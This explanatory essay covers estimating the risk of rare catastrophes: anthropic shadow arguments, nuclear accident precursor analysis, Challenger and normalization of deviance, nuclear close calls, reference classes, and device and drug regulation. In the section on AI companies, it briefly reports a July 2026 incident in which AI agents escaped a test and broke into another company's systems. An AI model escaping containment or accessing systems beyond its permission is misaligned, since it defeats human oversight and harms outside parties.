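Some researchers doubt that humanity's survival is good evidence even about natural risks. We could not find a total extinction in our own past, because we would not be here to look for it. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) use the title phrase for catastrophes missing from the record for this reason. They argue that people who rely on the record systematically underestimate how often such catastrophes happen.

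*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) had already set out the reasoning in a simple model. Suppose a supervolcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in some long period, and people have a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, about 500 have no eruption, and people survive on 50 of the other 500. That leaves 550 planets with people, of which 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. Survivors who took 9% to be the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

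In general, if P is the chance of a catastrophe and Q the chance of surviving it, the share of survivors with a catastrophe in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The deadlier a type of catastrophe is, the more its frequency in survivors' pasts understates its true probability. If nobody could survive it, no survivor has one in their past, however common such catastrophes are. Ćirković concludes that the past record is no basis for predicting these events.

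Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, accept this worry and look for evidence that avoids it. Many disasters that could destroy the Earth would also leave traces elsewhere. If cosmic accidents often turned planets into black holes, for example, one of the planets from Mercury to Neptune might have become one in the last 4.6 billion years, and astronomers can tell from the planets' gravity that none has. Vacuum decay, which Bostrom discussed in connection with particle accelerators, is the hard case because its bubble of destruction would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it before it arrived.

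Tegmark and Bostrom used the date at which the Earth formed to estimate a limit on how often vacuum decay occurs. If it were frequent, few regions of space would last long, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom estimated how many habitable planets formed at each time t and multiplied this by e^(−t/τ), the probability that a region of space lasts until then, where τ is the average time between catastrophes. From the result, they calculated what share of observers would live on a planet that formed as late as the Earth. The share would be less than 5% if τ were less than 2.5 billion years, and less than 0.1% if τ were less than 1.1 billion years. Their limit is therefore at most about one sterilising event per billion years.

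*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that a planet's formation date is generally no guide to the risk of catastrophe. The objection is good for disasters that destroy planets one at a time, since new planets can keep forming afterwards. The extended version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper relies on the formation date only for vacuum decay, which would also prevent new planets from forming.

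Snyder-Beattie and colleagues kept the 200,000-year record and tried to measure the bias. They assumed that humans could study their own past only after some step, such as developing language or writing, and asked what the record shows under that assumption.

If the step comes by chance, with the same probability every year, the bias is small. However rare the step, the limit of 1 in 87,000 rises to no more than about 1 in 53,000, and the limit of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. This is because species that survive long enough to reach the step tend to reach it early. Suppose that human species last 1,000 years on average, while the step takes a million years on average. The few species that reach it will typically do so after only about 1,000 years, so their histories will be short. A history of 200,000 years is therefore still strong evidence against such a high risk.

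The bias becomes severe if science cannot develop early. If it always takes exactly 200,000 years, every species that can examine its past will find at least 200,000 years of survival, whether extinction is common or rare, so the record is uninformative. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such fixed timing implausible. If species like ours lasted 10,000 years on average, fewer than one in 200 million would last 200,000 years. Anyone who accepts that much luck should also accept some chance that science develops early. The actual timing of human development varied considerably, since artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

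### Thomas's reply

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) argues that there is no bias to correct. In its Supervolcano case, one person lives on Earth in each generation until life ends. Before each generation, a supervolcano has an unknown chance of erupting, and each eruption has a known chance of killing everything. Jack, who lives after a great many generations, learns from the rocks how often eruptions have happened. Thomas says that Jack should use this frequency, unadjusted, as his estimate of the chance of an eruption.

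He compares it with a case called Barking Dog. Jacob tosses a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads. Each time his dog Gemma sees heads, she has a known chance of barking, but in this experiment she never barks. Heads stand for eruptions, and barks stand for fatal eruptions.

Suppose that Jacob gets 2 heads in 22 tosses, and that Gemma has a 90% chance of barking at each head. He wants to know whether the coin is fair or lands heads only one time in 11. If he reasons like Ćirković, he will notice that when Gemma stays silent, even a fair coin shows heads on average only one time in 11. He might then suspect that the coin is fair and that his record is misleading. But a fair coin would probably have landed heads about 11 times, and Gemma would almost certainly have barked. The calculation has to include both facts:

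| Evidence | Probability if the coin is fair | Probability if heads come 1 time in 11 | Odds between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma never barks | 0.0002% | 15% | 79,000 to 1 for the biased coin |
| 2 heads in 22, given her silence | 28% | 1.9% | 15.3 to 1 for the fair coin |
| Both together | 0.00006% | 0.28% | 5,200 to 1 for the biased coin |

Jacob would have reached the same 5,200 to 1 by counting the heads and ignoring the dog. Once he knows there were two heads, the probability of the dog staying silent is 10% × 10%, or 1%, whichever coin he has.

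Thomas thinks believers in an anthropic shadow focus on the evidence in the middle row and neglect the evidence in the top row. The factor of 5.5 correctly compares the true chance of an eruption with the frequency that survivors should expect to find if they already know that chance. But Jack knows the frequency and wants to work out the chance, so the factor doesn't answer his question.

However, a fatal eruption would have prevented Jack from existing, whereas a coin toss doesn't affect whether Jacob exists. Thomas deals with this by adding Jill, who lives on Mars at the same time as Jack and learns everything about Earth's history. Mars has no risk of extinction, so if life on Earth had ended, Jill could have found out. She can therefore treat Earth's survival as ordinary evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack has the same evidence as Jill, except that he knows he is Jack and she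 knows she is Jill, and neither fact has any bearing on volcanoes.

Thomas suspects that a comparison with fishing has misled people. Someone who catches only big fish with a wide-meshed net has learned nothing about the small ones. But if an expert designed the net to catch every fish in that particular pond, its wide mesh is evidence that the pond has no small fish. Survival is like the expert's net, because the frequency of deadly eruptions affects whether anyone is alive to study them.

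He applies the same reasoning to the models of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. They take it for granted that humans at some point became able to study their past, and ask what the length of the record adds. Thomas counts the whole observation as evidence, which is that humans have lasted 200,000 years and reached this stage within that time. Its probability is

e^(−μt) × (probability of reaching the stage within t years, for a species that lasts that long)

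The part in brackets does not depend on the extinction rate μ, so it cancels in any comparison between rates. The original limits of 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 14,000 therefore stand, even if the stage takes a fixed 200,000 years. The same approach tightens the limit on vacuum decay. Taken at face value, 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay imply an average gap between events of at least 4.5 billion years, compared with Tegmark and Bostrom's 2.5 billion at the same level of confidence.

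### Whether being alive counts as evidence

The dispute depends on whether people may treat their own existence as evidence or must assume it from the start. Toby Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier essay with much the same argument as Thomas's, tests this with a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times out of 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives, and must then choose a gun for a second round. If survival is no evidence, the player has no reason to prefer either gun. But a player who plans from the start to keep the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while one who plans to switch has about 1 chance in 1,000, because switching guarantees one turn with the deadly gun.

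Crisford's example seems decisive for anyone who wants to use probabilities to make choices. Jonas Moss, a commenter who had argued that people must take their existence as given, withdrew his argument after Crisford presented the example to him.

Crisford found that the anthropic shadow holds under two assumptions. The first is that the universe contains so many inhabited planets that some will have survivors whatever the risk. The second is that people should reason as if they were drawn at random from all observers at exactly the same stage of their planet's history. Everyone in that group is a survivor, so survival to this stage is no evidence about the risk. If the group also includes people at earlier stages, survival becomes evidence again. Crisford sees no good reason to choose the narrower group, and it is unclear what "the same stage" would mean on an alien planet.

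Lukas Finnveden described a weaker version of the effect in the discussion of *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Rose, 2024), a forum post about Thomas's paper. He considered people who have survived the first of two periods, where the risk per period is equally likely to be 1 in 2 or 1 in 10. With one planet, their survival should lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 35.7%. With two planets, and one common rule for counting observers, the probability falls only to 38.5%. A small shadow can therefore remain under that rule, though Finnveden doubts that any effect of significant size is real.

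Thomas's own argument also needs a contestable premise. On some theories, someone who learns which person in the world they are should then consider worlds with fewer people more probable. That would change the odds of any coin toss that affects how many people exist. Thomas replies that ordinary reasoning about chances should not depend on such effects. Most people would agree, but philosophers who study self-location have not settled the matter.

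There seems to be no published rebuttal of Thomas, though the question was still open in 2026. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) describes an ongoing dispute over whether to treat the existence of life as evidence or assume it from the start, and its own argument works only if life counts as evidence. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) proposes that people reason from all the evidence they have, including in principle their memories, which is close to Thomas's starting point. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that uncertainty about selection can affect any kind of object and that observers are not a special case. On balance, Thomas has the better argument, because the alternative is such bad advice for the player with two guns.

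### Dangers newer than the record

Both sides can agree that humanity's long survival is almost no guide to the safety of a technology that did not exist for most of that time. Tegmark and Bostrom say their limit does not generally apply to disasters that only new technology makes possible, such as nuclear annihilation and engineered microbes. Thomas opens his paper by saying that there is little evidence to go on when a catastrophe would be of a new kind. If Thomas is right, survival counts in full as evidence, but only for the years the danger has existed.

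Ten years of use without a disaster offers little reassurance about a technology, because the one-in-ten limit is still about a 21% chance of disaster per year. If the anthropic shadow is real and the disaster would kill everyone, even that limit no longer holds. But if a disaster would leave survivors, as a nuclear war probably would, people could observe it in their past, so the limit of 3% a year for nuclear war needs little or no correction for the shadow.

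The long record of survival is evidence about a new technology's safety if the same kind of event has been happening in nature. Tegmark and Bostrom extend their limit to particle accelerators on the grounds that cosmic rays cause comparable collisions far more often than the machines do. The strength of that argument depends on how closely the natural collisions resemble those in accelerators, which is a question for physics.

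## Near misses and small failures as evidence

Most large accidents need several things to go wrong, and the first of them happens far more often than the whole sequence, so a disaster that has never happened may still have started many times. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) describes near accidents as events that did no harm but could have done so under slightly different circumstances. *On the application of near accident data to risk analysis of major accidents* (Khakzad, Khan and Paltrinieri, 2014) points out that major accidents alone provide too little data for conventional statistics, which is why industries with rare but disastrous accidents collect data on near accidents.

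### The precursor calculation

An analyst begins with an event that could lead to disaster and lists the barriers that would then have to fail:

rate of disaster = rate of starting event × P(first barrier fails) × P(second barrier fails, given that the first has failed) × …

Suppose a nuclear plant loses its outside electricity once every 20 years, and its emergency generators fail 1 time in 100 when this happens. If they fail, the crew has a 1 in 50 chance of not restoring power before the reactor core overheats. The rate of core damage is then 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.02 per year, or one accident every 100,000 years.

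Confirming that rate directly would take about 300,000 years of accident-free operation, by the rule of three. The separate factors are easier to measure. A hundred such plants together lose outside power about five times a year, and engineers can test the generators as often as they like. The crew's chance of failure is the hardest to estimate because crews seldom face the real situation.

Analysts can also use the same chain to score an event that stops partway. Once the plant has lost outside power, the chance of core damage is 0.01 × 0.02, or 1 in 5,000. If the generators then fail, the chance rises to 1 in 50.

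The calculation goes wrong if the analyst overlooks a common cause. Suppose one power loss in ten comes from a flood that also disables the generators. The generators then fail in about 11% of power losses instead of 1%, which makes core damage 11 times as likely, even though their results in routine tests are unchanged. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside power and the tsunami that followed flooded the generators.

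*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) repeats the sociologist Charles Perrow's warning that organizations often multiply the small failure probabilities of separate components and then ignore the tiny result. The paper adds that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified, because of how the components interact. An analysis that models safety as a chain of barriers omits such an accident unless someone has already thought of it.

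### Precursors at American reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has scored reactor incidents in this way since 1979, when it started its Accident Sequence Precursor Program a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island that March. In 1978, an expert committee had recommended more use of operating data.

The law requires nuclear plants to report failures of safety functions, and NRC inspectors work at every site. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, calls compliance "virtually absolute". An initial screening removes about 85% of the reports. For the rest, analysts estimate how likely the event was to end in core damage. If the report describes a fault found before it caused trouble, they instead estimate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. The threshold for a precursor is generally 1 in a million,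 and a significant precursor has an estimate of at least 1 in 1,000.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) lists a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama with the highest score, 0.4. An engineer using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to a tray of cables, and one reactor lost all its emergency core cooling systems. Operators cooled the reactor with other pumps.

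The list also includes a precursor to the Three Mile Island accident. In September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open. Analysts scored this event at 1 in 1,000. Eighteen months later, a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island, operators misunderstood the situation, and part of the core melted. Scoring the Davis-Besse event earlier might have helped to prevent the accident, but the programme did not exist in 1977, and analysts scored the event only after the accident.

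The programme's first report examined about 19,400 incident reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. From these, its analysts estimated that severe core damage would occur about once in 435 years of reactor operation. At that rate, American commercial reactors would have had about nine such accidents in the roughly 4,000 reactor-years they have run since, but they have not had another. There is evidence both that reactors became safer and that the estimate was too high. The estimate for 1980–1981 was 14 times lower, which Sattison attributes partly to more reliable systems and additional protective features. The NRC also accepts that its early, simplified calculations may have exaggerated some events, although its early screening missed others.

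Counting near misses without weighting them by risk would be misleading. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. Eliminating half of the other 72 would nearly halve the count but might reduce the total risk by less than a fifth.

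### Two readings of a near miss

After a near miss, some people say the safeguards worked, and others say they should not have been needed. The two groups are looking at different parts of the chain of events, and the evidence about one part can be much stronger than the evidence about the other.

Suppose a plant's designers expect a certain dangerous event once in 1,000 years, while critics expect it once in 10. It happens once in the first ten years, and a barrier prevents an accident. The probability of exactly one event in that period is about 1% if the designers are right and 37% if the critics are, so the odds shift towards the critics by a factor of 37. The barrier's success is much weaker evidence of its reliability. A barrier that fails 1 time in 100 had a 99% chance of holding, and one that fails 1 time in 10 had a 90% chance, so the odds shift towards the more reliable barrier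 by a factor of only 1.1.

A near miss is more reassuring if people already know how often the triggering event happens. If a hospital's backup generator has started in all 300 of the hospital's power cuts, another power cut is no cause for alarm, and another successful start slightly improves a good record.

It also matters whether a designed barrier or chance stopped the event. A designed barrier will usually be there next time, and engineers can test it. If a falling load misses a worker by a metre by chance, nothing will make the next one miss. The evidence is mixed when four barriers fail and the fifth holds, because a designed barrier prevented the accident but the other four proved weaker than expected.

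Experiments suggest that people tend to credit good design for what was really luck. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate the manager of a space mission that had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by chance. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one. In another experiment, the researchers gave two groups the same failure data but told only one group about earlier near misses. That group felt safer and made riskier choices.

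In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found the same effect for hazards such as hurricanes and storms that threaten oil rigs. People took fewer precautions after a near miss when they thought of it as a disaster that did not happen, but more when they thought of it as a disaster that almost happened.

Feeling safer after a lucky escape can be reasonable, since any safe outcome is some evidence about a danger of unknown size. But a single escape is weak evidence, and even weaker when good failure data are available.

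### The Space Shuttle

The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a vehicle before Challenger's last launch. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) reports that management put the risk of losing the vehicle at 1 in 100,000 per launch, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100, a disagreement similar to the one about its engines. The flight record could not show who was right, because a shuttle with a 1 in 100 risk per launch would survive 24 flights 79% of the time.

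The damaged O-rings were much better evidence. Hot gas had damaged these seals on seven of the 24 flights. For the total risk to be as low as 1 in 100,000, a damaged seal would have had to fail completely less than once in 29,000 times. Seven survivals are far too few to show that, since they rule out only a failure chance above about 35%, with 95% confidence. This calculation treats all seven cases alike and ignores the cold, which increased the risk.

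NASA was reassured when space shuttles returned safely despite damage to their booster seals. On one flight, hot gas had eroded a seal to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode at all. Likewise, if an ordinary load cracks a beam in a new bridge a third of the way through, the bridge does not have a safety factor of three.

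The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the "normalization of deviance" in her 1996 book on the launch decision. An organization breaks one of its own safety norms, no disaster follows, and after enough repetitions people treat the violation as normal. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that this doesn't require anyone to be reckless. Engineers openly recorded the damage to the seals, and the people who approved the launch believed it was safe.

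Six months before the Challenger launch, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster contractor Thiokol, warned managers that the seals could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". The night before the launch, he and his colleagues argued for hours against flying in the cold, and Thiokol at first recommended a delay. One NASA official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. After that, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. By then, NASA expected the engineers to prove that the launch was unsafe.

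Space shuttles flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and two were lost with their crews, a rate of about 1 in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of at least two losses would have been 39%. At 1 in 100,000, that chance would have been about one in a million.

The second shuttle lost was Columbia, which broke apart in 2003 while returning to Earth. A piece of insulating foam had come loose during launch and made a hole in its wing. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without destroying one, and NASA had come to accept it. Vaughan's book had described the same mistake seven years before the accident.

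### Nuclear close calls

False alarms and crises that could have led to nuclear war are also near misses, but people disagree about how close they came to war. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, apparently because sunlight reflected from clouds had registered as launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm before he could be certain.

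A designed barrier stopped the first event, since independent sensors exist to catch such errors. The second is harder to classify. Petrov's job was to assess alarms, so in a sense he was a barrier too. But another officer might have decided differently, and nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had passed on the warning. Pessimists think the world was lucky that he was on duty. Optimists reply that several more people would have had to make mistakes before anyone launched a missile.

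The size of this disagreement is easy to calculate. Suppose there were ten close calls in 77 years. If each had a 1% chance of leading to war, they added an average of 0.13% a year to the risk. If each had a 30% chance, they added 3.9% a year. The 30% figure is hard to believe, because the world would have had less than a 3% chance of avoiding war in all ten. A wide range of lower figures remains plausible. Kennedy put the chance of war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, which would by itself add at least 0.4% a year to the average.

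The list of events is as uncertain as the scores, because no law makes nuclear-armed states report their false alarms to an outside inspector. Many incidents became public only decades later, through declassified files and memoirs. Close calls are evidence against the claim that safeguards prevent false alarms and dangerous misunderstandings, but they don't show how often such events would lead to war.

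### Does the pattern fit AI companies?

Barkett and colleagues argued in September 2026 that the companies building advanced AI are vulnerable to the same drift as NASA. They identify four causes. Commercial pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, and past success makes the next risk look acceptable. Warnings get lost between departments, and outside overseers grow too close to the organizations they oversee. Besides Challenger, they examine Three Mile Island, where operators had come to rely on improvised workarounds, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

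The comparison between Boeing and AI companies is closest on oversight. Boeing employees did much of the safety certification that the American aviation regulator was supposed to supervise, and AI companies largely write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies. Success also affects later decisions in a similar way. Barkett and colleagues argue that each generation of AI models released without catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next. A clean record is some evidence of safety, so they go too far in calling it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence. But they are right to recommend that each more capable generation have its own safety evidence, since a record from weaker models may not apply to stronger ones.

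The word "deviance" fits AI less well. NASA's engineers knew the seals were not supposed to erode, and they could measure the erosion. AI developers have few settled standards to deviate from, and it is often unclear whether a model's strange behavior is a warning. Exceptions include the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. Barkett and colleagues accept that the comparison is imperfect, but think this difference makes the danger worse because nobody can correct a problem they can't see. They may be right, but if the problem is hard to see, the theory is also harder to test.

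A bigger weakness is that all three historical cases ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues say the cases show how the four causes operate, not how often they lead to failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found these causes in every industry it examined, including aviation. This makes it more likely that AI companies have them too. But Price estimates that commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. If an industry that safe has the same causes, finding them at an AI company is only weak evidence that a disaster is coming.

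AI companies also employ large safety teams and discuss these dangers more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness is not enough if an organization's structure stays the same. The 2003 Columbia accident supports their point, because by then NASA had every reason to know about the normalization of deviance.

Barkett and colleagues concede that the evidence so far, including resignations of safety researchers and repeated revisions of safety policies, fits both companies that are learning and companies that are drifting. They suggest comparing the dates and direction of policy changes, because a learning company should revise its policies when new safety information appears, while a drifting one should loosen them in response to competitors. The policies are public, so researchers could check this without waiting for an accident.

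## Judging a new technology by older ones

When a technology has no accidents or near misses of its own, people can still judge its safety by the records of older technologies. Before a new rocket's first flight, for example, an insurer has to price the risk that it will fail, and would naturally look at the early flights of other rockets. People who expect advanced AI to turn out well because earlier inventions did are making a looser estimate of the same kind.

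### Borrowing a failure rate

To estimate how likely an outcome is with a new technology, an analyst chooses a group of past cases, called a reference class, works out how often the outcome happened in that group, and adjusts that rate for known differences.

Under the US Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the failure estimate for a rocket with fewer than two flights had to account for all previous launches of vehicles "developed and launched in similar circumstances". After two flights, it had to account for the rocket's own results. The current rule is much the same, and the Federal Aviation Administration published draft guidance on the calculation in *Advisory Circular No. 450.131-1, Probability of Failure* (2025).

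In one count of rockets' first and second flights since 1980, 15 out of 151 failed, or about 1 in 10. An engineer might lower that figure for a rocket with a well-proven engine, or raise it for a company that has never built a rocket.

The failure rate borrowed from other rockets should count for less as the new rocket builds its own record. Suppose an engineer treats the other rockets' record as equivalent to ten flights of the new rocket, with one failure. After ten real flights without a failure, the estimated failure rate falls from 10% to 1 in 20, or 5%. If the engineer had treated that record as equivalent to 100 flights with ten failures, the estimate would have fallen only to 10 in 110, or about 9%. The choice between these weights depends on how similar the engineer thinks the other rockets are to the new one.

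### The reference class problem

Every rocket belongs to many classes. Suppose a company is about to launch a new solid-fuel rocket, built mostly from parts with long flight histories, and an insurer is covering the $200 million satellite on board. Feynman's figures for solid-fuel rockets supply two more classes:

| Reference class | Failure rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| First and second flights of new rockets | 1 in 10 | $20 million |
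| All solid-fuel rockets | 1 in 25 | $8 million |
| Solid-fuel rockets of mature design | 1 in 50 | $4 million |

All three classes are defensible, because the rocket is new, burns solid fuel and consists mostly of mature parts. But the highest estimate is five times the lowest.

The usual margins of error don't cover this disagreement. For the 151 early flights, the 90% confidence range is 1 in 16 to 1 in 7, and both of the other rates fall outside it. The range accounts for chance variation within the class, but not for the possibility that the insurer has chosen the wrong class.

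A sensible rule is to use the narrowest class that has enough cases to give a reliable rate. But there may have been only a handful of first flights by solid-fuel rockets made from proven parts. If the insurer keeps adding details to the class definition, the class eventually contains only the new rocket, which has never flown.

The same event can belong to many classes and have a different frequency in each, so its probability seems to depend on which class is chosen. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and have often treated it as a difficulty for people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it also affects most other accounts of probability, including those that define it as a degree of belief. If degrees of belief only have to be consistent with each other, it is unclear why anyone should rely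 on them when making a decision. If they also have to fit the evidence, people need to know which class's frequency to use.

Hájek asks separately what an event's probability is and which probability to act on. His answer to the first question is that probabilities are always relative to some condition. The rocket has one probability of failure given that it is new and another given that it burns solid fuel, and the two do not contradict each other. But the insurer can charge only one premium, so it still has to choose which probability to act on.

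Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that statistical tools can reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once. A car insurer with a million customers can check its predictions against results for young drivers, city drivers and owners of red cars, and correct them wherever they fail. Roth and Tolbert accept that these tools cannot solve the problem for an individual case, which is what anyone judging a single new technology faces.

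The disagreement can be much larger than a factor of five. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for the risk that AI more capable than humans would cause human extinction within 50 years. Three of them gave these averages:

| Reference class | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Species facing a newly arrived, more capable species | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% |
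| Other alleged causes of human extinction, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0.005% |

The highest figure is more than 1,200 times the lowest. Even within the first class, a different method of averaging gives 0.5% instead of 6.7%.

No invention has caused human extinction, so the figure for inventions comes from a prior rather than an observed frequency. The prior counts as half an extinction and half a survival, which makes the estimate 0.5/(n + 1) after n threatening inventions without an extinction. Freitas-Groff's results for this class range from 0.6%, which corresponds to counting about 80 inventions, to 6.3%, which corresponds to about seven. He acknowledges that deciding which inventions once seemed threatening is subjective, and offers his figures only as rough starting points.

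### The argument from past inventions

The broadest class for comparison is everything people have ever invented, and its record is good, judging by the gains in income and life expectancy that Beckstead and Ord describe. The class is so large that nobody can accuse its users of picking convenient cases. It also includes inventions that had no close precedent, such as anaesthesia and powered flight, so the comparison can still apply to an unprecedented technology.

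Predictions of disaster have a poor record. In the early 1970s, critics of in vitro fertilisation warned that it might produce babies with severe abnormalities. The first baby conceived this way, Louise Brown, was born healthy in 1978, and more than ten million others have followed. The epidemics that some biologists feared from recombinant DNA did not occur either. Without a complete list of such predictions, nobody can say exactly how many failed, but it is reasonable to be sceptical of the next one.

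Still, the average of past outcomes can miss a rare disaster. Suppose one technology in 1,000 does 10,000 times as much harm as a typical technology does good. New technologies would then do far more harm than good on average. But a society that had tried 100 of them would have about a 90% chance of having seen only good ones, and historians relying on that record would recommend developing more.

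Some technologies were also safe partly because people worried about them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit these gases and later phased them out, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. The warning shouldn't be counted as a failed prediction, because the worst was avoided partly by acting on it.

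Beckstead and Ord say that good governance may have substantially reduced the risks of the past two centuries. If so, the historical rate of disaster applies only to technologies that people handle with similar care. Suppose one technology in ten would cause a disaster without precautions, and precautions prevent nine out of ten of those disasters. The historical disaster rate would then be 1 in 100. If a government dropped the precautions because that rate seemed low, the rate would rise to 1 in 10.

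People who warn of a disaster can claim too much credit when it doesn't happen. Before 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that stored years as two digits. Little went wrong at the new year, even in countries that had spent far less, so people still argue about how much of the work was necessary.

The older technologies or events used for comparison may also lack the feature that makes the new case dangerous. Natural diseases have never wiped out humanity, partly because, as Beckstead and Ord point out, a germ that kills all its hosts dies out with them. Natural selection therefore limits how destructive natural diseases become. That limit doesn't apply to germs designed in a laboratory, so the record of natural diseases offers less reassurance about them.

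Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) make a similar complaint about AI in *AI Risk Skepticism*, writing that using the past to argue that AI will be safe "stands on shaky ground". They quote a sceptic who points out that nobody rushed to write rules for aeroplanes before working out how to fly. They reply that AI is already in use, so developers have to work on its capabilities and its safety together. Their complaint seems right for the worst outcomes, but it also applies to using the past to argue that AI will be dangerous.

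### Precedent in food, device and drug law

Regulators have to make decisions even though the reference class problem is unsolved, so some laws specify which precedents count. In the European Union, a food is "novel" if people there did not eat it to a significant degree before 15 May 1997, when the first novel food law took effect. A company needs authorisation to sell such a food. A traditional food from outside the EU can take a shorter route if a significant number of people in at least one country have eaten it as part of their customary diet for at least 25 years. Member states and the European Food Safety Authority then have four months to raise safety objections. Fonio, a West African grain, entered the European market this way.

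A long history of use is good evidence that a food doesn't quickly poison people. It is weaker evidence about slow harms, especially where few doctors kept records. People in South and Southeast Asia have chewed areca nut for thousands of years, even though it causes mouth cancer. A history of use also covers only the traditional way of preparing a food. Some varieties of cassava are safe after soaking and cooking but contain dangerous amounts of cyanide when raw.

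Since 1976, American law has let manufacturers sell many medical devices by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale. Manufacturers often don't need to run a clinical trial, which saves a great deal of time and money when the change is minor, such as a new handle on a familiar surgical tool.

The earlier device may itself have reached the market by the same route, so small differences can add up over a long chain. If each generation of an implant is 5% larger than the last, the tenth successor is 63% larger than the original, although nobody approved a change of more than 5% at any one step.

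Judging a new device by older ones can go badly wrong, as it did with the ASR artificial hip. Its ball and socket were both metal, and as they rubbed together they could shed particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. The FDA cleared the American version without a clinical trial because it was similar to earlier devices. Its maker, DePuy, recalled the ASR worldwide in 2010, after data from England and Wales showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Brent Ardaugh and colleagues later traced the chain of earlier devices behind that clearance. It went back more than five decades and included metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had abandoned because too many failed.

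The poor results of those older hip implants were evidence about the ASR, but under the law, its resemblance to them counted mainly as a reason to allow it onto the market. A fair use of precedent would also have counted their failures against it.

Kushal Kadakia and colleagues examined this problem more widely in *JAMA* in 2023. They studied devices in the FDA's most serious class of recall, for faults that could cause serious injury or death. Of the 127 whose predecessors they could identify, 44% had relied on a predecessor with a recall of the same class, about six times the share among comparable devices without such a recall. By Bayes's rule, a device that would otherwise have a 1% chance of a serious recall has about a 6% chance if its predecessor had one. Most devices with a recalled predecessor would still avoid a serious recall, but the increase in risk is large enough to justify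 a closer look.

New drugs normally have to pass clinical trials of their own, and even then many turn out to have problems that the trials missed. Nicholas Downing and colleagues, also writing in *JAMA*, followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. By 2017, 71 (32%) had a safety problem that led to a withdrawal, a new warning of the most prominent kind or a public safety notice from the FDA.

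The 222 approved drugs are a useful reference class for anyone who assumes that approval settles the question of safety. But an analyst has to choose the outcome as carefully as the class, because the rates differ widely. A patient estimating the chance that doctors will learn something new and worrying about a drug should start from 32%. For the chance that the drug will prove too dangerous to sell, the starting point is about 1.4%, since only three of the 222 were withdrawn for safety reasons.

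### Searching for precedents for AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", argue that no reference class can supply a useful probability of human extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they describe a spectrum of how well reference classes work. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data, which is good enough for an insurer. Probabilities of political events are harder to estimate. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock points out that Greece leaving the euro would have been the first exit of its kind, but would also have belonged to broader classes such as failed negotiations and withdrawals from international agreements.

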